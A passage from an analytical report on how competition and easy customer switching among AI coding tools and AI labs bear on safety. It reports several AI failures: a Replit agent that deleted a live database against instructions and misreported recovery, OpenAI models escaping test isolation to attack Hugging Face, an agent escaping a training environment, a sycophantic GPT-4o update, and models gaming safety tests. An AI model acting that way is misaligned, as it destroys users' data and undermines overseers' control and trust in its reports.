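Claude Code grew through both declines. JetBrains' figures imply that about 12% of developers used it at work in September 2025, just after that summer's bugs, and 18% did in January 2026. In January, 91% of its users were satisfied with it, and it had the highest customer loyalty scores of any coding tool in the survey. Its share then more than doubled by the summer of 2026, a period that includes the entire second decline.

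凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) estimates that Claude Code's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar projection) was over $6 billion at the end of March 2026 and over $10 billion at the end of April. By these figures, the weeks with the most complaints were among those in which its revenue grew fastest.

That growth slowed sharply in July, when revenue stayed between $14 billion and $15 billion. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew by 5.2% and Codex by 20.8%, according to the tracking firm TickerTrends. The spring's failures may have contributed by damaging Claude Code's reputation, but other causes are at least as plausible. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on the day Anthropic published its explanation, and three weeks later it began offering free usage to businesses that switched. Claude Code may also have been running out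 of new developers to attract.

None of these sources follows the same developers over time, so they can't rule out that many Claude Code users left. If a third of the developers who used Claude Code in January had stopped by the summer, its share would still have reached 39% as long as new users made up 27% of all developers. Nolan reports that some users said they had cancelled but gives no count. There seem to be no public figures for how many left, how many came back or how many kept paying while doing more of their work in Codex.

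Complaints can also put off people who haven't chosen a tool yet. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot's command-line tool were 216% higher where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used it than where nobody had. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that this may be because similar people work together. But if colleagues do influence one another, complaints could spread in the same way, but only about faults that people notice, such as ones that slow everybody down.

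### Security flaws that nobody sees

Code can do what the programmer wanted and still let an attacker in. For instance, a web form may store customers' addresses correctly but let anyone who types a certain command read all of them. The programmer who tests the form sees that it works. If thieves use the flaw two years later, the programmer may not connect it with the coding tool that wrote the form, and the customers never chose that tool.

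The security company Veracode has measured how often models introduce such flaws. In results cited by Nolan, Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of the coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, 50% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5, and around 30% for OpenAI's models. Over 100 such tasks, a team using Opus 4.7 would therefore get vulnerable code about 22 more times than a team using OpenAI's models, before any review.

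Popularity doesn't follow these rates. Claude Code had more than twice as many users as Codex in the summer of 2026, although Claude's models did much worse in the test. Two companies are too few to show that popular tools are generally less secure, and developers had other reasons to prefer Claude Code. The rates are also for models, and a tool can add its own security checks. Copilot and Cursor have no single rate because both let customers choose among several companies' models.

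The measured flaw rate stayed about the same from Opus 4.1 (August 2025) to Opus 4.7 (April 2026), while Claude Code's share of developers grew rapidly. Customer demand for safer code was evidently too weak to bring the rate down. The test can't show whether Anthropic tried to lower the rate and failed. The results also predate Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models.

The Veracode results are poor evidence of how badly the spring's faults affected Claude's code, although Nolan presents them as a sign of it. Older Claude models had almost the same flaw rate, and the faults were in Claude Code, not in the models. A measurement by the security firm TrustedSec, which Nolan also reports, may be better evidence. TrustedSec's head, Dave Kennedy, said his team had found a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it doesn't show how much of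 the drop concerned security.

Many developers say they worry about security. In a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% a year earlier. There seem to be no public figures on how many have changed tools because of security concerns.

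### Agents that delete data

A coding agent that can run commands can also destroy a user's data. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a service for building software from plain-language instructions, had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days and announced that the service would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

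A developer would notice such a failure when it happened but would almost never encounter it while choosing a tool. Suppose that an agent destroys data in one session out of 10,000. A developer who tries it for 30 sessions has a 0.3% chance of seeing this happen. If the company runs a million sessions a day, it would see about 100 cases daily and could precisely measure a risk that its customers have to guess.

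Replit's use seems to have grown after the incident. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 27% of respondents had used it, up 22 percentage points from the 2025 survey, and more respondents were interested in using it over the next six months than any other tool of its kind. The later survey was much smaller and may have reached different people, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Replit might also have grown faster without the incident. Still, the company made its fix after one customer's story had spread widely, and no public figures suggest that it was reacting to a loss of customers.

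### Asking permission or acting alone

The simplest protection is to make an agent ask before it does anything risky. But each question interrupts the developer, and someone who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve the next without reading it. An agent that doesn't ask saves time but can do more damage before anyone notices.

An invented example shows how the developer's interest can differ from everyone else's. A developer runs ten sessions a day with the agent above, which destroys data once in 10,000 sessions, and each loss costs her 40 hours of work. Her average loss is

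10 × (1/10,000) × 40 hours = 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes a day.

If permission requests take ten minutes a day, she saves time by turning them off, even if they would prevent every loss. Suppose each loss also wastes 160 hours of her customers' time. The average time lost, hers and theirs combined, is then 12 minutes a day, so the requests save more time than they take, but most of the benefit goes to her customers, who have no say in her settings. A company competing for her business has a reason to offer the version that interrupts less.

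So far, most developers say they keep some control over AI agents. In Stack Overflow's survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% block them from making changes to a system without approval.

But some heavy users may want fewer interruptions. One senior developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that slow answers were useful because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". That works badly if the agent stops every minute to ask a question. In Stack Overflow's survey, 77% of those who coordinated several agents used agents every day, compared with 54% of those who used one at a time. Checking every step becomes harder as the number of agents grows, although running several doesn't necessarily mean leaving them unsupervised.

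No survey in this report compares tools by how often they interrupt users or measures whether people switched for that reason. An experiment could give developers the same agent with different permission settings and record which setting they kept. The default would probably have a large effect on the result. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, most users stayed with the new default despite repeated notices, and many might also keep a default that lets the agent act without asking permission.

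### Which failures switching punishes

Coding companies respond fastest to threats to their usage and revenue, and slowest to harms that developers can't see.

| Problem | When a developer notices | Evidence that customers left | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival offers more usage for less money | At once | Scattered reports, no counts | Anthropic raised its limits within hours |
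| The tool's work gets worse | Within days, though the cause takes longer to find | Some reported cancellations, but continued growth | Anthropic reversed its changes after 4 to 34 days |
| An agent deletes data | At once for the victim, hardly ever during a trial | No counts; Replit's use appears to have grown | Replit announced safeguards within days |
| The tool writes insecure code | Often after an attack, or never | No figures | Claude's measured flaw rate stayed about the same for eight months |

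Because customers could easily switch to Codex, their complaints about a visible decline in quality probably carried more weight. The records don't show how much that threat mattered compared with Anthropic's own wish to have a good product or the embarrassment of bad publicity. They suggest that any punishment was mild while the market was growing fast. Now that 90% of professional developers use coding agents every week, companies will find fewer first-time users to replace those who leave, and the next decline of this kind could hurt their business more.

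Having more experienced customers won't by itself make security flaws in a coding tool's output easier to see. Developers could compare tools on security if independent testers regularly published flaw rates for complete tools, tested with their usual settings and checks. Even then, security would affect a developer's choice only if she cared about a risk that falls largely on the people who use her software.

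## What AI companies' release decisions and policies show

Customers' behaviour matters to the argument only if companies respond to it by cutting safety work, and companies seldom publish how they decided to release a model. When they do, they discuss what users liked and what rival laboratories might do, but hardly ever mention customers who might leave. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays for safety, even though their customers could switch more easily than before.

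### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a bad release. It describes an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time and had received five major updates in about a year.

OpenAI trains such an update by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

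OpenAI then put the model through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | Whether the answers seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
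| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but neither was yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. It launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the ...", a decision it later called wrong.

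The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. By then the model had flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Small trials are bad at detecting this kind of harm. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 2,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the update would harm 250,000 of them. A trial with 10,000 users would include only five harmed users, some of whom might give the flattery a thumbs-up, since people often preferred it in the experiments on sycophancy.

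Users' preferences therefore contributed to the release of an unsafe product, but it is less clear that the threat of switching did. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival's launch or a fear of cancellations. A company worried about losing subscribers would watch ratings and usage closely, but so would a monopolist that wanted people to use its chatbot more. In its first account, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That focus could have been a response to competition or simply a result of measuring what is easiest to measure.

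The withdrawal came too quickly for OpenAI to have learned much from monthly renewals. Complaints and publicity probably mattered more. Willison had already heard from several journalists looking into the story.

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates, because it had not announced the one in April. These changes reduce the influence of user approval, which had decided the April release.

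### Shorter tests and late reports

Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Its sources blamed competition with other AI companies. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. The Decoder also mentions these reports in its article on OpenAI's revised safety rules, which combine automated tests with in-depth reviews.

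A shorter test is not necessarily worse if a computer can do in an afternoon what took a team a month. However, the GPT-4o update gives some reason for doubt, because its automated tests looked good while the people who used it had misgivings.

Some safety reports also came late or not at all. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. Google called the release experimental and published the card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because it didn't consider the model a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Customers can't reward the company that tested more when reports are missing, though a missing report doesn't prove that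 a company skipped the tests.

No public data set seems to record how long each company tested each model. To check whether testing gets shorter after a rival's launch, researchers would need the date testers received the final version, the planned release date and the actual release date. The evidence now consists of what sources have told journalists and a few conspicuous omissions, mostly from 2025.

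Even a complete record of how many days companies spent testing would be hard to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A week of testing may therefore reveal less than it once did. More frequent testing isn't always better either. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. That explanation is plausible, but a company that wanted to release models faster might give the same one.

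### What the rules say about rivals

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company will manage severe risks from its models, and most of the commitments are voluntary. Some frameworks let the company do less if its rivals do less.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

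The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because, once criminals can use a careless company's model, a second similar model may add little to what they can already do. Each company that follows could make this argument, and it gets easier to make with every release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary.

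OpenAI's managers can also overrule the company's safety advisers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach. In August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices in late September.

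Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't meet them. Semafor reports that an executive defended the change by arguing it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

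Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic grants that this situation has not yet arisen, but it changed its policy in anticipation. Its promises now depend on where its competitors stand, and they centre on "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

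| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
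| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases where it hasn't promised one. Those cases include a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models.

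The second promise is less likely to apply when there are more competitors. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of being able to show strong safety measures. The chance that all of them can is 64% with two rivals and 41% with four. If easy switching helps small laboratories survive, it could loosen Anthropic's commitments even if none of Anthropic's own customers leave. This is an inference, and it would fail if the newcomers never built highly capable models.

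Google DeepMind left itself similar flexibility in version 2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it published in February 2025 and has since revised. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

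### Companies that accepted a cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI temporarily slowed down alone. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability in the company's own framework.

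OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The company also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

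A written rule may have helped here. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI could have disputed the preliminary evidence, but it treated the threshold as possibly crossed.

OpenAI's customers lost little at first. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued, so subscribers kept the models they had and waited longer for better ones. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no figure for lost customers or revenue.

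Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic wasn't responding to a particular security incident. It was also ahead of its competitors at the time, by many accounts, and a six-week delay is less risky for a company in the lead.

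Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, accepted a weaker product to limit misuse. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement on that test.

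That choice is notable because developers can switch between open-weight models especially easily. It protects third parties, while customers who test their own security would have preferred a model with stronger hacking skills. Moonshot also had fewer alternatives than OpenAI, which can monitor its users, because nobody can supervise a model on a stranger's computer. The weaker hacking skills don't seem to have hurt Kimi's standing much. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Kimi led the open-weight models on a general capability index in early December. An 81% score is still high enough to worry about. The decision might also have been harder if most of Moonshot's customers had been paying for hacking skill.

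These companies evidently had some room to be careful despite commercial pressure. It is hard to judge how much, because companies have an incentive to announce costly precautions but not the tests they dropped.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's founders hoped that competition would make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and calls this a race to the top.

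Amodei's evidence is mostly about employees. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He mentions customers only briefly: "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media."

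It makes sense that recruits would have more influence than customers. An experienced researcher can judge a company's safety work much better than a subscriber can, and hears from friends inside whether the company keeps its promises. Staff can sometimes see how safe a product is for third parties, which buyers can't. Still, the claim comes from a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them.

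The evidence that customers reward safety is weaker. Anthropic's rapid gains among first-time business buyers fit Fortune's heading "Safety leads to sales," but businesses also bought Claude because it was good at programming. Claude's popularity also grew even though Anthropic's models did worse than OpenAI's in Veracode's security tests. To separate these reasons, researchers would need to know which contracts Anthropic won or lost over safety. In the best-known case, the Pentagon dispute, the customer wanted fewer restrictions.

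Amodei also writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, which suggests that safety does not always pay for itself. Presumably some precautions attract customers and others only cost money. Dafoe proposed using "safety" to mean the second kind.

### Calls for common limits

By mid-2026, many employees of these companies no longer trusted competition to produce the rest of the needed investment in safety. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even though all would gain from restraint. Altman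 conceded in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while export controls stay in place. The title of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, suggests that OpenAI was also asking for a slowdown.

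The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it and agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's race model, the audits could make each month of research less dangerous but wouldn't slow anyone down, because a laboratory would still gain as much from arriving first.

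Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would fill part of this gap. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. Under it, AI companies would agree on limits to how far a model's ability may exceed people's, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It argues that companies need shared rules so that the careful ones don't fall behind. As Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke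 the rules.

Limits that apply to every company would address the companies' main complaint, that restraint by one mainly benefits the others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accordingly combines "collective action among frontier labs" with government measures that change their incentives. Shared limits would also make easy switching less dangerous, because customers who left a careful company could not find a faster one.

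### Whom the limits would protect

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial incentives make AI riskier, but objects to letting him decide what to do about it. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Slowing down then could preserve the company's lead. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

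Whether such rules would favour the leaders depends on their design. A cap on capability restricts the most advanced company first and lets the others catch up, which would make products more alike and make it easier for customers to leave the leader. A rule that fixed every company's rate of progress would instead preserve the current ranking.

Audits and risk reports cost smaller companies more per user because the total cost depends little on a company's size. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with 100 million users would pay 10 cents per user and one with 500,000 users would pay $20. Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. If governments ignored that advice, the rules could leave customers with fewer providers to switch to, and a company would then risk losing fewer customers if it let its quality slip.

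A leading company can be right about a danger and also profit from the remedy, so none of this shows that the proposals are insincere or wrong. The best answer to Karpf's objection is for someone other than the companies to set and enforce the limits, which Anthropic's policy also describes as likely the best arrangement.

### Which pressure the companies name

| Decision or proposal | Pressure named, and by whom |
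|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User approval (OpenAI) |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Rival companies (the Financial Times' sources); OpenAI credits efficiency |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Rival laboratories with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Rival laboratories that would not pause |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Commercial incentives and authoritarian states |
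| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Rival laboratories; countries' stake in having the most capable AI |

In their own explanations, the companies hardly mention investors. Karpf does, describing a race "to win market share and attract investor cash". The companies write about pleasing customers but never suggest that those customers are about to cancel.

This silence is only weak evidence that companies don't fear cancellations, because admitting that they weakened tests to protect subscription revenue would invite lawsuits. Blaming rivals also helps them argue for common rules. Companies that mention rivals may have several concerns in mind. A competitor with a better model may take customers, attract researchers and investors, win government contracts, or use the model to build the next one sooner. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats competition as both a commercial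 and a national matter, and credits it with giving people choice.

Comparing customers with different switching costs doesn't help much either, because a company usually tests a model once and then sells it both to students who can leave in a minute and to insurers who can't. Comparing the years before and after Anthropic and Google introduced their import tools wouldn't isolate the tools' effect, since models also became more dangerous, revenue grew and governments took more interest over the same period.

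The public evidence so far links shortened precautions to competition in general, but it doesn't show how much of that competition is for customers who can easily leave. Internal records such as emails and calendars could show whether a company moved a launch forward after its sales staff forecast cancellations, and whether it dropped a planned safety test to do so. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and they might be able to see such records.

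## Evidence from other industries with weak and strong lock-in

Outsiders can't yet tell how much the fear of losing customers affects safety decisions inside AI companies, but researchers have measured similar effects in other industries. They have studied car testing, hospitals and airlines, where many customers can go elsewhere. Easy switching was associated with better safety in some of these markets and worse safety in others. The best-documented case of strong lock-in is Microsoft's cloud security, which the US government reviewed.

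### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test car emissions for the government. A driver whose car fails must get it repaired and can then have it retested at any garage. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. But they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, even though those cars pollute the air for everyone else.

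*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 to find out whether competition leads facilities to pass cars that should fail. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points higher, depending on the controls used. Only 7% of cars failed, so even the lower figure means that about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail passes when there is one more rival nearby.

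Garages in crowded areas may differ from others in ways unrelated to competition. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect was strongest where garages had the most to gain from cheating or could cheat most easily.

| Group | Change in pass rate with one more nearby rival |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less | No significant change |
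| Garages open to the public | +0.09 points |
| Garages that test only their owner's fleet | No increase |
| Cars from 1996–2000, on which cheating is easier | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |

The difference between older and newer cars is especially convincing evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that take many miles of driving to become ready again. The test allows two unready indicators on cars built before 2001 and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on older cars.

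The comparison with luxury cars comes closest to showing the effect of switching costs. Competition made garages more lenient towards drivers who might leave, but not towards luxury car owners, who tended to stay. However, these owners may also mind a repair bill less, and so care less about getting a lenient test.

Garages have a financial incentive to pass cars that should fail. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and repairs bring in much more money than tests. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200 a year, of which a garage typically kept half as gross profit. About 42% of cars came back to the same facility the following year. If returning customers brought all their repair work with them, failing the Jeep would cost the garage about $50 in expected profit, roughly twice the price of the more expensive test. The risk of punishment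 was small by comparison, as the state revoked or suspended the licences of 175 facilities in 2010, about 1.5% of the total.

Competition between close neighbours still explains only a small part of the cheating. With 1.6 nearby rivals on average and seven million tests a year, it would account for roughly 10,000 extra passes, compared with 490,000 failures. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass by fraud. Even 20% would mean about 120,000 cars a year in New York, though much of that research concerned an older test that was easier to rig. Rivals further away may add to the pressure.

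A broader study of corporate misconduct suggests the opposite. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that companies under competitive pressure spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. After misconduct, companies did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. The two findings are compatible if customers disliked most of that misconduct, unlike the misconduct in New York, which drivers wanted.

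### Hospitals that compete for patients

England's hospital reforms also combined fixed prices with more freedom to leave, and the results look much better. From January 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose among several hospitals. The government paid hospitals a set price per patient for each procedure, so hospitals lost income when patients went elsewhere.

Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, tested the effect on 433,325 heart attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. They compared how quickly death rates fell before and after the reform in areas with more and less competition. After the reform, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell by 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation higher. At the average level of competition, one standard deviation is the difference between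 an area with the equivalent of about two equally sized hospitals and one with nearly four. The national death rate fell by about 0.6 points a year over the whole period, from 15.6% to 12.0%.

Heart attack patients seldom choose a hospital, because an ambulance usually takes them to the nearest one. This helps the study, since a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. It also means the benefit must have been indirect. Cooper and colleagues think that competition for planned operations led to better management throughout the hospital, which would also have helped patients who couldn't choose.

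Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, reached a similar result with data from about 160 hospitals. They measured market concentration as the sum of hospitals' squared market shares, which is high when one hospital treats nearly everyone. When concentration fell by 10%, deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.46%, or about a third of a percentage point, without higher spending. Better hospitals also gained more patients for planned care after the reform than worse ones, which suggests that patients or their doctors could tell which hospitals were better.

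Without the adjustments for hospitals' patients and staff, the estimated effect on heart attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and not statistically significant, but the effects on heart attack deaths in any location and on deaths from all causes remained significant. The reform had no detectable effect on waiting times or on infections with the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA.

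Critics also dispute how much competition achieved. A medical journal editor writing for the Health Foundation thought competition "might have a marginal benefit" at best, too little to justify a title like *Death by Market Power*. Other health economists found that hospitals with many rivals had already been catching up before patients gained the right to choose, and that competition made no difference to deaths from stroke. But Cooper and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before the reform. A later study supports them with evidence from a different group, heart bypass patients, who could choose their hospital. In *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, Gaynor, Propper and Seiler report that the reform saved lives among these patients.

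English hospitals had also competed in the 1990s, with worse results. At that time, local health authorities bought care in bulk and could negotiate prices. Cooper and colleagues review research from that period that linked competition to higher heart attack mortality. Hospitals may have moved resources from medical care to shortening waiting times, which buyers could easily observe.

The later reform fixed prices, but it also gave buyers more information. Family doctors, who help patients choose, see how one patient's treatment went before they refer the next, and from 2007 a government website published death and infection rates. In the 1990s, buyers had very little information on quality. Because prices and information changed together, comparing the two periods doesn't establish whether the change in pricing or the change in information mattered more for quality.

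Fixed prices also work only if they are high enough. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, paid California hospitals a fixed price for heart attack patients, and more competition was associated with more deaths. A hospital that loses money on each patient has no financial reason to attract more, and the researchers suspected that Medicare was paying too little.

### Whether patients leave after a data breach

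*The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) measured how many patients left US hospitals because of leaked medical records, whereas the English studies did not measure departures caused by a particular failure. Since 2009, US law has required hospitals to tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and to inform the media and the government if it affects more than 500 people. Patients therefore learn about a failure they could not have observed themselves.

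Kwon and Johnson matched 406 cases of breached hospitals with 355 hospitals that had no breach, based on earlier patient numbers, spending, computer systems and other characteristics. A breach had no short-term effect on the number of visits. Over three years, hospitals with more breaches or more leaked records lost significantly more visits and admissions in competitive local markets, but not in markets where patients had few alternatives.

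This is the most direct evidence from any of these industries that customers punish a safety failure less when they are locked in, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Hospitals that leak records repeatedly may be badly run in other ways that drive patients away, and competitive markets tend to be in cities, where people may hear more about breaches. The delay also makes it harder for a company to tell how much business it lost because of a failure. A manager who looked at visits soon after a breach would conclude that patients didn't care.

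Surveys alone don't show clearly whether patients leave a healthcare provider after a data breach. In one that Kwon and Johnson cite, 57% of respondents said they would want to find another provider if theirs lost their records. In a later one, 71% said they rarely left a provider after a breach. Many thought that breaches were unavoidable and affected most providers (61%), or that comparable care was too hard to find elsewhere (67%). The belief that most providers have breaches is a reason to stay even when leaving is easy.

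High switching costs may not stop every customer from leaving. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research using phone location data in which some patients changed providers despite what the researchers call "daunting switching costs".

*Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* points out that hospitals can advertise to improve their image and limit the loss of patients. The fear of losing patients therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better security. An AI company could also respond to a scandal by advertising.

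### Airlines with little profit

Competition can also affect safety by reducing the profit that pays for it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Passengers can't inspect engines or maintenance logs, so an airline that spends less on engines or maintenance is unlikely to lose customers before something goes wrong.

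Rose related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin prevents losses caused by an accident from being mistaken for its cause. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

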